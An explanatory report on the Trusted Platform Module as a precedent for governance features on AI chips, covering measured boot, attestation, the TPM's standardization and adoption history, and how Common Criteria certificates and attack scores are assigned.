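# The Trusted Platform Module as a precedent for certified governance features on AI chips

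## What a Trusted Platform Module does and why it is compared with AI chip controls

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security processor that stores cryptographic keys for a computer, records which software the computer loads at startup, and signs reports of that record so that a remote party can check them. Nearly every PC contains one. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium, writes the specification. Companies such as Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Nuvoton make the chips, and independent laboratories test many of them against published security requirements.

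The TPM has more recently come up in a debate about AI chips. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones, but officials have no reliable way of knowing where a chip goes after it is sold. Some policy researchers therefore propose chips that can prove roughly where they are, stop working when their licence runs out, or report how much computing they have done. Any such feature would be in a machine whose owner may have good reason to defeat it. Certified TPMs have been in that position since the early 2000s, and researchers have broken several of them.

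### The parts of the chip

In *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (2013), Osborn and Challener trace the module's design to the malware of the late 1990s. Malware that runs with the same privileges as antivirus software can switch that software off and hide. A computer therefore needs somewhere outside its main memory to record what it is running. The designers also wanted the chip in as many PCs as possible, so it could add no more than about a dollar to the price of each. Osborn and Challener give that budget as the reason for making the chip passive, meaning that it acts only in response to commands from the computer's software.

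The TPM contains an engine for encryption, digital signatures and hashing, a random number generator, a small amount of permanent memory, counters that only go up, and a set of platform configuration registers (PCRs), which hold the record of the boot. It has too little room to store many keys, so when software requests a new one, the TPM encrypts it under a root key that stays in the chip and returns the encrypted copy for the software to store.

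### Measured boot

A hash function turns data of any size into a short, fixed-length number, and nobody can feasibly find other data that gives the same number. In TPM vocabulary, to "measure" a program is to hash it. In a measured boot, each program hashes the next one and sends the result to the TPM before handing over control. The firmware measures the boot loader, the boot loader measures the core of the operating system (the kernel), and so on.

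Software cannot write to a PCR directly. Apart from a reset, the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) allows only one way of changing it, an operation with the name Extend:

> new PCR = hash(old PCR followed by the measurement)

In a toy version with two-digit numbers, the "hash" of a four-digit number is its remainder after division by 97, and the register starts at 00. In the second column, somebody has altered the boot loader.

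| | Normal boot | Altered loader |
|---|---|---|
| Register at the start | 00 | 00 |
| Measurement of the loader | 41 | 58 |
| Register after step 1 | remainder of 0041 = 41 | remainder of 0058 = 58 |
| Measurement of the kernel | 62 | 62 |
| Register after step 2 | remainder of 4162 = 88 | remainder of 5862 = 42 |

The kernel is the same in both columns, but the final value is 42 instead of 88 because the change in step 1 affects every later value.

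By step 2 the altered loader controls the machine and can send any measurement. With the toy hash, it could hide the alteration by sending a false measurement of 11. That makes 5811, whose remainder is 88, the same value as an honest boot. A real TPM uses a hash such as SHA-256, where the register holds 256 bits and finding a false measurement that produces the honest value would take something like 2^256 attempts. So the loader can add entries to the record, but it cannot remove the entry that the firmware made about the loader before running it.

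The whole process depends on the first program, since nothing runs earlier to measure it. Osborn and Challener want that code completely write-protected, because an attacker who could alter it could send the TPM the known good values while running any software. The Trusted Computing Group calls such components "roots of trust" and defines them as elements that "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". The TPM's own storage and reporting are also roots of trust. Because misbehavior can't be detected, the consortium relies on certification. A certificate can name the maker of a TPM and the depth of its evaluation, and the consortium expects competent experts to have done the evaluating. Much of the trust in these components therefore depends on what the evaluators examined.

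### Sealing

Sealing uses the registers locally. Software has the TPM encrypt data or create a key, and the TPM releases the data or key only when chosen PCRs hold specified values.

A familiar example is BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. Microsoft's *How Windows uses the TPM* explains that BitLocker keeps a key in the TPM that works only if the measurements match the expected ones when the Windows boot manager runs. If a thief starts a stolen laptop from a USB stick, the thief's operating system runs, but the measurements are different, so the TPM withholds the key and the disk stays unreadable.

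Legitimate changes also alter the measurements, which can lock users out of their disks. Microsoft gives users a recovery key in case the values change unexpectedly. In the consumer version, the TPM records who signed the boot software instead of the exact code, so ordinary updates do not cause a lockout.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation sends the same record to an outside party. A server that admits only healthy machines to a company network, for example, must check that the report is fresh and that it comes from a real TPM rather than from malware imitating one. These checks rely on a chain of proof that begins at the factory.

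1. Each TPM contains a secret random seed, from which it derives its endorsement key (EK), a pair of keys unique to that chip. The private half stays inside. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the public half, which vouches that this key belongs to a genuine TPM.
2. Software on the computer asks the TPM to create a second pair, the attestation key. The TPM will use this key to sign its own internal reports, and it checks any outside text first, so that nobody can trick it into signing a forged report.
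3. The software sends the public attestation key and the EK certificate to a certificate authority. The authority encrypts a challenge with the public endorsement key and ties it to that particular attestation key. Only a TPM that holds both can recover the challenge. When the right answer comes back, the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key.
4. The verifier, meaning the party that wants the report, picks a random number and sends it over. The TPM combines that number with the current PCR values and signs the result with the attestation key. The specification calls this signed report a quote.
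5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number. A recording of last week's healthy report would contain last week's number and fail.

The TPM uses a second key, the attestation key, to protect privacy. The endorsement key identifies one machine for life, so websites could pool their records on that machine if they all saw it. A computer can have as many attestation keys as it needs, and Microsoft creates separate ones so that different recipients cannot track the same device.

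If the keys are still secret, a valid quote proves only that some genuine TPM has received a certain series of measurements since its last reset. The verifier must decide whether those measurements describe good software. It can keep a list of known hashes or rely on software makers' signatures. Because reputable makers also ship vulnerable code, the Trusted Computing Group expects verifiers to need some way of revoking particular versions. In practice, the computer also sends a log of the individual measurements. The verifier applies the Extend rule to the log and checks whether the result matches the signed value.

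A quote also doesn't show which machine the TPM is attached to. For that, the specification provides a separate "platform certificate", in which an authority vouches for the physical link between a particular TPM and a particular computer. This link matters little for an office PC, but it would matter much more for a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars in a country where its owner is not allowed to have it.

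### What a TPM leaves to others

None of the three functions stops a program from running. The Trusted Computing Group says explicitly that a platform may enter any state, "including undesirable or insecure states", as long as it reports them accurately. Something outside the module decides how to respond. In the examples so far, BitLocker left the disk locked and the network server denied the machine access.

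People often confuse this with Secure Boot, in which the firmware checks the boot loader's signature and refuses to start it if the signature is wrong. The Trusted Computing Group itself confuses the two in an explainer for the general public, where it writes that the boot process "will not occur if there's a mismatch". Under the group's own specification, a TPM cannot stop the boot process. The claim is closest to true on a machine with a sealed disk key, where Windows fails to start after a mismatch because it cannot read its own files.

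Windows also stops the chain of measurements once the operating system has reached its starting state. Microsoft presents this as a protection for the user, because the record does not show which applications are in use. A TPM on an ordinary PC can therefore provide evidence of how the computer started, but very little about what it did afterward.

### Four kinds of TPM

The specification defines commands and behaviour and leaves open what the TPM consists of. Four kinds are in common use.

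| Kind | Where it runs | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | A separate chip in its own package | Makers design it against physical tampering, and it gets the most demanding evaluation |
| Integrated | Dedicated hardware inside a chip that also has other jobs | Hardware resists software bugs, but nobody designed it specifically against tampering |
| Firmware | Code on the main processor, in a protected area (a "trusted execution environment") | The processor keeps other programs out of that area |
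| Virtual | Software at a cloud provider, one instance for each virtual machine | The provider's own software and hardware |

There are also software emulators, which developers use for testing. The descriptions in the table follow the Trusted Computing Group, which ranks the discrete chip highest. That ranking reflects what each kind is meant to achieve, and actual designs sometimes fall short. All four answer the same commands in the same format, so a verifier who receives a quote has to learn from the certificates which kind of TPM signed it. The kind matters because firmware and discrete TPMs can differ greatly in how hard it is to extract a key.

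### On-chip governance mechanisms

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, introduced the phrase "on-chip governance mechanisms" in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). The term covers features of an AI chip, or of hardware closely tied to it, that let an outside party verify or limit where or how the chip is used. Later papers often call them hardware-enabled mechanisms.

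*Location verification.* A server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away, or about 1,000 if the signal went through optical fibre. Using several servers can narrow the area. Delaying the reply only makes the chip look farther away, and a regulator can treat a suspiciously slow chip as missing. As O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the scheme works only while the owner cannot read the private key. An owner who extracts the key can load it into another device left at the approved address.

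Under one type of AI chip control, the chip needs a digitally signed licence that covers a fixed amount of work, such as a number of operations. A meter on the chip counts the work, and when the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its operator gets another. A serial number prevents the operator from reusing a licence, and a device number prevents its use on a second chip. Intel already sells something similar, Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock functions of a processor they have bought.

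In workload attestation, the chip signs measurements of what it has computed, such as the amount of computation in a training run. More ambitious versions would show that a developer had kept certain data out of the training set or run a required safety test, without revealing the model or the data.

These three controls differ in how closely they resemble the TPM. Location verification is the closest, since it needs a certified key, a random challenge and a signature, all of which a TPM has. It also needs a clock on the verifier's side. Workload attestation uses a signed report as a TPM does, but the report contains the kind of information that Windows leaves out. Expiring licences differ most, because they require the chip itself to stop working, and a TPM is a passive part that only answers commands and cannot make the chip stop.

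### The case for the TPM as the closest precedent

CNAS uses the TPM as evidence that governance features on chips are not an unusual idea. *Secure, Governable Chips* includes it in a short list of mechanisms already in use, with the iPhone's block on unauthorised applications and Google's remote checks on its own data centre chips, and says that many multiplayer games rely on the TPM to prevent cheating. Eleven months later, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) repeated the example in nearly the same words.

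Games are the most telling example on the list because the person being checked owns the machine, whereas Google is checking its own property. O'Gara and colleagues note that chip security has mostly served to protect the user's secrets, but in AI governance the user may be the attacker. A gamer who cheats is one of the few everyday examples of such a user, though the stakes are far lower and players don't set up laboratories to cheat. CNAS warns that the products now on sale were mostly not built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. In 2024 it estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts twenty mechanisms by readiness and still places on-chip metering, which licences and workload reports both need, among those that require research and lack working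 prototypes.

The TPM's functions are already in use, but not yet at the required security level. Even so, the TPM combines more of the relevant features than any other widely used device.

The Trusted Platform Module is an open standard that rival companies implement. The consortium publishes the specification as the *TPM 2.0 Library*, most recently as version 185 in March 2026, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC approved an earlier version in 2015. A scheme for AI chips would probably need a similar standard if it were to cover several chip designers and governments outside the United States were to trust it.

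Outside laboratories also certify TPMs. The protection profile for PC TPMs, which sets out what an evaluation must cover, is public, and the Common Criteria (2025) portal has a version dated December 2025. Proposals for AI chips already include similar checks. O'Gara and colleagues, for example, suggest routine audits against standards modelled on FIPS, the US government standards that cover cryptographic hardware, among other things.

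TPMs are also a useful comparison because verification schemes for AI chips would reuse remote attestation almost step by step, and because TPMs are so widely deployed. The Trusted Computing Group says they are in over two billion devices, though in a 2026 press release, *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks*, it counts only "more than a billion" devices with any of its technologies. By either count, a great many TPMs are in machines that neither the chip maker nor the verifier controls. Researchers can also buy them and take as long as they need to attack them, which is why so much is known about their flaws.

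Chip industry specialists make the association too. According to *Trusted Chips*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, they have traditionally used "trust" to mean only two things, one of which is the TPM.

Calling the TPM the closest precedent is a judgement that depends on which resemblance matters most. Smart cards and payment terminals are strong alternatives for studying physical attacks by the holder. Banks and pay-television companies give smart cards to people with a motive to break them, and payment terminals erase their keys when someone opens the case. The TPM is a better precedent for how competing firms agree on a design, how a laboratory certifies it, and how someone across a network decides whether to believe what the chip reports.

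## How the TPM was standardized and came to be in nearly every PC

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft announced the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) on 11 October 1999. A mailing-list copy of their press release, Metzger's *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance Invites Companies to Join* (1999), is mostly about online trade. Forrester Research expected online sales between businesses to grow from $43 billion in 1998 to $1.3 trillion in 2003, and the founders complained that companies with networks of PCs had no standard hardware functions to base trust on. They aimed to propose a specification by the second half of 2000 and to license it openly. They also promised that owners would keep "complete control" over the information on their computers, which critics soon disputed.

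More than 70 companies joined the alliance within a month. The Register's *Intel, MS, other names face fresh privacy row* (2000) noted that members had to sign non-disclosure agreements to learn more about the plans. The alliance released version 1.0 on 30 January 2001. *IBM Industry Group Unveil Secure Platform* (McConnell, 2001) reported that more than a hundred businesses had joined by then.

Two years later, Tech Monitor reported that IBM was the only one of the alliance's members to have brought products to market. Jim Ward of IBM said the specifications were fine and that companies move at different speeds. The alliance's steering committee also had to decide unanimously, so one or two companies could block everyone else, though Ward said this rarely happened.

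In April 2003, AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft replaced the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance with the Trusted Computing Group. A two-thirds majority could now make decisions. Members now had to license relevant patents on reasonable terms, where previously they had only had to disclose them. They also had to pay dues, which *Trusted Computing Group Forms* (Fisher, 2003) put at $7,500 to $50,000 a year. The article reported that most of the alliance's 200 members learned of its end from a mass e-mail that morning.

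By July 2003 three companies were selling TPMs and two PC brands were using them, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Introduction and brief technical overview* (2003). The overview lists Nvidia, now the leading designer of AI chips, among the group's members.

### Versions 1.1b and 1.2

Version 1.1b, from 2003, was the first to spread widely. According to *History of the TPM*, a book chapter by engineers who worked on the specification, TPMs of this version could already create and store keys and attest to the boot sequence. But manufacturers had used slightly different interfaces, so their chips needed different drivers, and the pin layouts also varied.

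Version 1.2 fixed most of those problems. *Trusted Computing Encryption Chip Updated* (Hachman, 2003) dates its release to 5 November 2003. *History of the TPM* gives its development period as 2005 to 2009, but those dates can only refer to later revisions. The group finished the last revision in March 2011.

Several changes in version 1.2 came from seeing what customers did with their machines. Companies often erased the disk of a new PC to install their own software, which deleted the endorsement key's certificate that the manufacturer had stored there. Version 1.2 therefore gave the TPM about two kilobytes of permanent memory, where the certificate could be kept. It also required a defence against repeated password guessing. Privacy groups had complained that hardly anyone was running the certificate authorities that were supposed to keep attestations anonymous, so version 1.2 added direct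 anonymous attestation, which works without them.

Cost ruled out other features, including a clock. A TPM loses power when the PC is off, so a clock would have needed a battery to keep running, and the designers doubted that a battery was worth the price. They settled for a timer that software can synchronize with an external clock.

They also decided early on that the specification would address software attacks but would not require resistance to physical attack. Manufacturers could compete on physical protection if they wished. This was sensible for a cheap part meant to protect its owner's secrets, but a standard for AI chips could hardly leave physical protection optional.

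### Why the group started again

In 2000 the TPM's designers chose the hash function SHA-1 over MD5, which was weaker but more widely used. Cryptographers found weaknesses in MD5 soon afterward. In 2005 three cryptographers published an attack on SHA-1 that cut the work of finding two inputs with the same hash from about 2^80 calculations to 2^63, a factor of roughly 130,000.

The attack on SHA-1 did little direct harm to TPMs. It let an attacker construct two inputs with the same hash, but imitating an honest boot would require matching an existing hash, which is harder. The Trusted Computing Group's *SHA-1 Uses in TPM v1.2* explains that the designers had usually mixed fresh random values into the data before hashing, and reports one corner case where they had not done this properly. But attacks on hash functions only improve with time, and SHA-1 was hard-coded throughout version 1.2, so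 the group began work on a replacement at once.

The working group was originally asked only to let makers change the hash function, but a size limit led it to redesign the whole TPM. The original designers had kept each of the TPM's data structures small enough to encrypt in one operation with a 2,048-bit RSA key, which leaves room for 256 bytes. A SHA-1 hash takes 20 bytes and a SHA-256 hash takes 32, so the structures no longer fitted with the longer hashes. RSA was too slow to use several times in a row, so the group adopted the usual solution of encrypting the data with a fast symmetric cipher and using RSA only to encrypt that cipher's key. This removed the size limit and let the engineers reconsider the rest of the design.

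TPM 2.0 identifies each algorithm by a number, so the Trusted Computing Group can add or retire one without rewriting the specification. The specification's writers hoped 2.0 would be the last major version.

Version 1.2 of the TPM had one hierarchy of keys and one owner's password for most administrative jobs. This suited a company where an IT department owned the TPM and an employee used it. But users also needed the owner's password for ordinary tasks, such as recovering after too many wrong password guesses. Version 2.0 has three hierarchies with separate controls: one for the computer maker's firmware, one for the owner's storage keys, and one for the endorsement key and related privacy decisions.

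David Wooten of Microsoft, who edited the TPM 2.0 specification, wrote an emulator alongside the text. Engineers unsure what a command should do could compile the specification and try the command. Microsoft later released the reference implementation as open source. Sharing code makes TPMs more consistent, but it has also put the same bug into several makers' products.

Software written for TPM 1.2 does not work with TPM 2.0. The earliest 2.0 revision on the Trusted Computing Group's list dates from March 2013, about eight years after the attack on SHA-1.

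| Version | Dates | International standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | January 2001 | None |
| 1.1b | 2003 | None |
| 1.2 | November 2003, last revised March 2011 | ISO/IEC 11889:2009 |
| 2.0 | March 2013 onward, version 185 in March 2026 | ISO/IEC 11889:2015 |

### Keeping the standard current

The consortium has revised TPM 2.0 much faster than ISO and IEC have. It published new revisions in 2016, 2019 and 2024, then version 184 in March 2025 and version 185 a year later. The international standard, ISO/IEC 11889, is still the 2015 text, which ISO reconfirmed in 2021. In 2026 a draft replacement reached the enquiry phase, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. A government that writes ISO/IEC 11889 into its purchasing rules is therefore asking for an eleven-year-old design.

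Some basic features took a long time to arrive. Until recently, a TPM could report on the computer's software but could not cryptographically prove which version of its own firmware it was running. The Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025) announced a fix and acknowledged that users could previously only assume the TPM was working correctly.

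Quantum computers could eventually break RSA and the elliptic-curve signatures that TPMs also use. Version 185 therefore adds two quantum-resistant algorithms, ML-KEM for keys such as the endorsement key and ML-DSA for attestation signatures. This was the first big test of the plan to swap algorithms without a new specification. The plan mostly worked, but the Trusted Computing Group also had to add new commands because ML-DSA signs a whole message instead of its hash.

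Existing chips do not gain post-quantum cryptography (PQC) automatically. Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026) describes terms that the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) published for buyers in August 2026. A "PQC-ready" TPM meets the group's latest profile for PCs, version 1.07. A "PQC-upgradable" TPM does not yet meet that profile but can do so after an update. The group was still planning to certify TPMs against the new profile, so buyers could ask a vendor for evidence but not yet for a certificate.

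### Business PCs and government buyers

Business computers got TPMs first. Hewlett-Packard and Dell followed IBM in including them, and by 2005, according to *History of the TPM*, it was hard to find a commercial PC without one. But hardly any software used them. Microsoft had hoped to build a protected mode of Windows, code-named Palladium, on TPM version 1.2, and a product manager told Tech Monitor in 2003 that version 1.1 did not fit the company's plans. Customers eventually got BitLocker disk encryption instead, in Windows Vista.

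The US Army also bought TPMs before it had a use for them. In March 2006 it purchased Dell and Gateway laptops with the chip, and it was preparing to require the chip in all its computers. The chief technology officer of an Army computing office told Nextgov, "We are pre-positioned with the hardware", but admitted that the Army had not fully integrated it with software (*Army requires security hardware for all PCs*, 2006).

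The whole Defense Department followed in July 2007, when its memo *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* required every new computer, down to handheld organizers, to have TPM 1.2 or later where the technology was available. Anyone who bought a machine without a TPM when one was available had to justify it in writing. The memo was mainly about encrypting laptops that staff might lose, and it justified the chip requirement by citing future encryption products and device authentication.

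Procurement probably did less to spread the TPM than these dates suggest. The chip was common in business PCs before the Army acted, and Route Fifty's *Presumed sensitive* (2007) described it as built into virtually all computers shipped to corporate and government customers. The military's rule gave manufacturers a strong reason to keep including it.

The department renewed the requirement in a March 2014 instruction. Ten years later, the NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) answered a question from organizations that had bought TPMs but not used them. They were complying with the instruction, which covers only purchasing, but other Defense Department rules require using the TPM for tasks such as protecting login credentials. The NSA also credits operating-system vendors' requirements with spreading TPMs, and these mattered far more for home computers.

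### Microsoft's requirement

Consumer PCs often lacked a TPM until Microsoft required one. According to Microsoft's *TPM recommendations*, new models for desktop Windows have had to include TPM 2.0, switched on by default, since 28 July 2016. Servers and small embedded devices are mostly exempt. TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices* reports that Microsoft said it would enforce the rule through its hardware certification program, which manufacturers could not easily ignore.

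Microsoft accepted firmware TPMs, which Intel and AMD offered as part of their processors and chipsets, so PC manufacturers could meet its requirement without the cost of a separate chip. Many homes therefore got a TPM with less physical protection than a discrete chip is supposed to have.

Disk encryption pushed in the same direction. BitLocker can work without a TPM, but Device Encryption, the simpler version for consumers, requires one.

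The 2016 rule applied only to new machines. Windows 11, announced in 2021, also required TPM 2.0 of people who wanted to upgrade a PC they already owned. Microsoft's *Windows 11 enables security by design from the chip to the cloud* justified this by citing the growing number of attacks on firmware, and said that every certified Windows 11 system would have the module. Many owners objected, but Hosking (2024), in *TPM 2.0*, a post on a Microsoft blog, called the requirement "non-negotiable" and told companies to budget for replacing hardware that lacked it. Free support for Windows 10 ended on 14 October 2025, so owners who stayed on it lost their regular security fixes.

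### Games that check the TPM

Game publishers have since started using TPMs to combat cheating. Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) announced that the PC version of *Black Ops 7* would require TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot. From the launch on 14 November 2025, the publisher would verify both by remote attestation through Microsoft's cloud servers, which is a stricter test than relying on software on the player's own PC.

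*Battlefield 6* has been less consistent. Its developers resumed strict enforcement of their TPM 2.0 rule in August 2026, according to *『BF6』シーズン4アンチチート強化、TPM 2.0の厳格化を再開* (taiga, 2026), a report on a Japanese gaming site. This implies that they had relaxed it earlier.

Microsoft plans to make such checks routine through a Windows feature, due for broad release in 2027, that will show a PC's security status to applications such as the game launcher Battle.net (TechSpot, *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security*, 2026). So remote attestation, which the founders promoted for business, is reaching the general public largely through video games.

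### Chips shipped and chips in use

Most published figures come from the Trusted Computing Group, the consortium behind the TPM, and count sales. Its undated *Enterprise Security* says that more than 100 million computers had shipped with a TPM, at a time when the Defense Department already required one. For its twentieth anniversary, the group said that more than a billion devices had adopted its technologies. Like the group's later totals, these are round numbers for publicity, and they are cumulative, so they include computers discarded years ago.

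The market research firm IDC forecast early on that 80 percent of new laptops would come with a TPM by 2009, but that figure also leaves out the older machines still in use.

The number of TPMs in working PCs is harder to find. Microsoft counted more than a billion Windows users in 2021, and nearly all new Windows PCs have had TPM 2.0 since about 2016, so the total today is probably at least several hundred million. This estimate is inferred from users and sales, and the number of users may differ from the number of PCs.

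A TPM in a working PC may also be switched off. The consortium originally promised that owners would have to opt in. Microsoft's *Enable TPM 2.0 on your PC* says that most PCs from the previous five years can run TPM 2.0 and explains how to turn it on. In September 2026, Microsoft was still adding a check to help companies find eligible machines whose TPM was off (Microsoft, 2026).

Even fewer PCs send attestations to anyone who examines them closely. In 2024, 17 years after the Defense Department began buying TPMs, the NSA found that few vendors published the known-good measurements that verifiers need. It knew of no finished product that used these measurements with attestation to decide which machines to let onto a network.

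### China and the limits of one standard

Some countries did not readily accept the TPM, despite its international approval. China developed its own equivalent, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which uses algorithms that the Chinese government selected: SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. Chinese rules from October 1999, the same month the TCPA launched, restricted the import and sale of foreign encryption products. Russia also controls imports of devices that encrypt. PC makers responded by selling some models in such countries with the TPM missing or disabled.

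Version 1.2 could not solve this, because it required RSA and SHA-1. Version 2.0 can include the Chinese algorithms, and the consortium has assigned vendor numbers to at least two Chinese manufacturers, Nationz and Sinosun. Microsoft alludes to the problem when it says that 2.0 may spare PC makers from making exceptions for "certain countries and regions". The countries then share a set of commands, but an American verifier who receives a report from a Chinese-made TPM must still decide whether to trust the company that certified its endorsement key. A Chinese verifier must make the same decision about an American or German TPM.

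### What this suggests for AI chips

The founders published a specification in 15 months and got TPMs into most business PCs in about six years, but Microsoft did not require them in ordinary new PCs until nearly 17 years after the effort began. No general law seems to have required any of this. The Defense Department's rules covered only its own purchases, a council of presidential advisers only recommended that the US government use TPMs, and Microsoft and the game publishers set conditions for using their own products. AI chips could move faster, since a few companies design nearly all the advanced ones and Nvidia alone could put a feature into most of them. But the TPM was a cheap part that PC buyers could usually ignore or switch off, and a location check or a licence on an AI chip is of little use if the buyer can do the same. Microsoft could insist on TPMs because people wanted Windows.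 The AI chip designers have similar power over their customers but would risk losing sales by using it, so the pressure would probably have to come from governments, through export licences or a legal mandate. The TPM's history offers almost no evidence about how well that would work.

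## What a TPM's certificates cover

Certificates are the public record of how laboratories have examined TPMs and tried to break them. Makers of discrete TPMs usually seek certification under both Common Criteria, an international scheme in which licensed laboratories test security products against written claims, and FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. The Trusted Computing Group also runs its own certification programme.

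A Common Criteria certificate means only that a laboratory examined one version of a product and, within a few months, found no attack easy enough to count under the published points table that evaluators use.

### From the protection profile to the certificate

STMicroelectronics' ST33TPHF2X, a discrete TPM for PCs, servers and embedded systems, received its current Common Criteria certificate in July 2026. Its certification documents are public, so an outsider can follow each stage of the process.

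An evaluation starts from the protection profile that the Trusted Computing Group, a consortium whose members include TPM makers, writes for all PC TPMs. An early profile, *Protection profile PC Client Specific Trusted Platform Module Family 1.2; Level 2* (2008), covered the old version 1.2. The current one, *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025), lists the threats a TPM must resist, the functions it must have and how deeply a laboratory must examine it. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, certified the current profile in April 2026, which establishes that the profile is complete and consistent. The consortium still chooses the threats, so the industry largely decides what a TPM certificate means.

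The maker then writes a security target, which states what a particular product consists of, what the maker claims it does, and under which assumptions. Collart (2026) sets out these claims for STMicroelectronics in *Trusted Platform Module ST33TPHF2XSPI TPM Firmware 1.771 ST33TPHF2XI2C TPM Firmware 2.771*. A target based on the TPM profile must adopt all of the profile's requirements, though the maker may add more.

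Next, the maker hires a laboratory. STMicroelectronics used one that Thales runs near Toulouse. The evaluators read design documents and source code, rerun some of the maker's tests, check security at the sites where the maker develops and produces the chip, and try to break the chip. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes the guide for scoring attacks on such chips, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The guide suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip and states that evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking one.

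The laboratory sends its findings to a national body, in this case ANSSI again, which decides whether to issue a certificate. According to ANSSI's *Rapport de certification / Certification report EUCC-3090-2026-68* (2026), the laboratory gave every task a "PASS". A separate review found that some of the chip's cryptography did not conform to French and European guidelines. The evaluators took this into account and found nothing that an attacker of the relevant strength could exploit. ANSSI warns that a certificate is not a recommendation and does not guarantee that a product has no exploitable vulnerabilities.

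### When the firmware changes

ANSSI's *Certificat EUCC-3090-2026-68* (2026) is valid for five years, but only for the named firmware versions in the configuration the laboratory examined. STMicroelectronics must report any vulnerability to ANSSI without delay and send an analysis of its impact.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462 of 8 December 2025* sets the rules for changes made after certification. A minor change, such as an editorial correction, does not weaken the assurance behind the certificate, and the certification body can handle it through a maintenance procedure. A major change may weaken that assurance and requires a new evaluation. The European Commission's examples of major changes include fixing an exploitable vulnerability.

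After someone finds a serious flaw in a TPM's firmware, the old version is still certified despite the known flaw, while the repaired version has no certificate until a laboratory has evaluated it. The Trusted Computing Group warns in its profile that a TPM may or may not still be certified after an update, and requires that users learn which. Until the new version is certified, a verifier that accepted only certified versions would reject the machines of owners who had patched promptly.

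A certificate can also go out of date while the chip stays the same, because attackers improve. The certification body can then order a reassessment. If the chip passes, the body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If the chip fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

### What EAL4+ means

Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, based on how thoroughly the laboratory examines a product. At EAL4, the maker must provide a complete description of the product's interfaces, a modular design and the source code, and the laboratory runs some of its own tests.

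A separate grade, AVA_VAN, runs from 1 to 5 and describes the strength of the attacker the product has to withstand. EAL4 normally comes with AVA_VAN.3. The TPM profile raises this to AVA_VAN.4, meaning an attacker with "moderate" potential. STMicroelectronics chose to go further, and Collart claims AVA_VAN.5, for an attacker with "high" potential.

The plus sign in "EAL4+" means only that the maker has added something to the standard package. The TPM profile adds the higher AVA_VAN grade, a procedure for handling reported flaws (ALC_FLR.2), and evidence that security at the development sites is sufficient (ALC_DVS.2). Another product could earn the plus sign with the flaw procedure alone. Two chips can therefore both have EAL4+ certificates even though laboratories tested them against very different attackers, so a buyer also needs to know the AVA_VAN grade.

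Even the official register can mislead on this point. ENISA's entry for the chip, *ST33TPHF2XSPI & ST33TPHF2XI2C* (2026), lists the AVA_VAN level as 4 in one row and AVA_VAN.5 in the next, while the level on the certificate is 5.

### Scoring an attack

To decide whether a chip meets its AVA_VAN grade, evaluators score each attack they find, giving harder attacks more points. They score the work of developing the attack and the work of repeating it on another chip with instructions from whoever developed it, then add the two scores.

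As an invented example, suppose that an expert finds a way to work out a TPM's endorsement key by measuring the chip's power use. Developing the attack takes seven weeks, requires documents that the maker shares only under a non-disclosure agreement, and uses up a handful of chips. The measuring equipment costs €60,000. Somebody less skilled can then follow the instructions and extract the key from another chip in four days. ENISA's table gives these points:

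| Factor | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month: 5 | Less than a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 |
| Access to chips | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | €10,000 to €200,000: 3 | €10,000 to €200,000: 4 |
| Total | 15 | 10 |

The total is 25. (A sixth factor applies when evaluators use special test chips with some protections switched off or with known secrets. It adds nothing here.)

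| Points for the easiest attack | The chip resists attackers with |
|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | No rating |
| 16 to 20 | Basic potential |
| 21 to 24 | Enhanced-basic potential |
| 25 to 30 | Moderate potential |
| 31 or more | High potential |

If this is the easiest attack the laboratory can find, the chip just qualifies for AVA_VAN.4 and fails AVA_VAN.5. If equipment costing less than €10,000 were enough, the total would drop to 21 and the chip would fail both. If the maker added protections so that each repetition took an expert more than a month, the total would rise to 31 and the chip would pass AVA_VAN.5, even though the attack still worked.

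A chip can therefore hold the highest AVA_VAN grade while its evaluators know of a way to break it. The grade means that the known attacks are difficult by a standard the guide takes from the smart card industry. ANSSI notes that the scale for smart cards and similar devices, including TPMs, is stricter than the general one for products such as software. But a university laboratory could carry out an attack rated at 31 points, and a government could do so more easily.

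Several entries also involve judgement. The evaluators often estimate how long repeating an attack would take instead of carrying it out in full. The maker can challenge the score before certification, and if the parties cannot agree, the certification body decides. The price bands also need regular revision because equipment gets cheaper and new tools appear.

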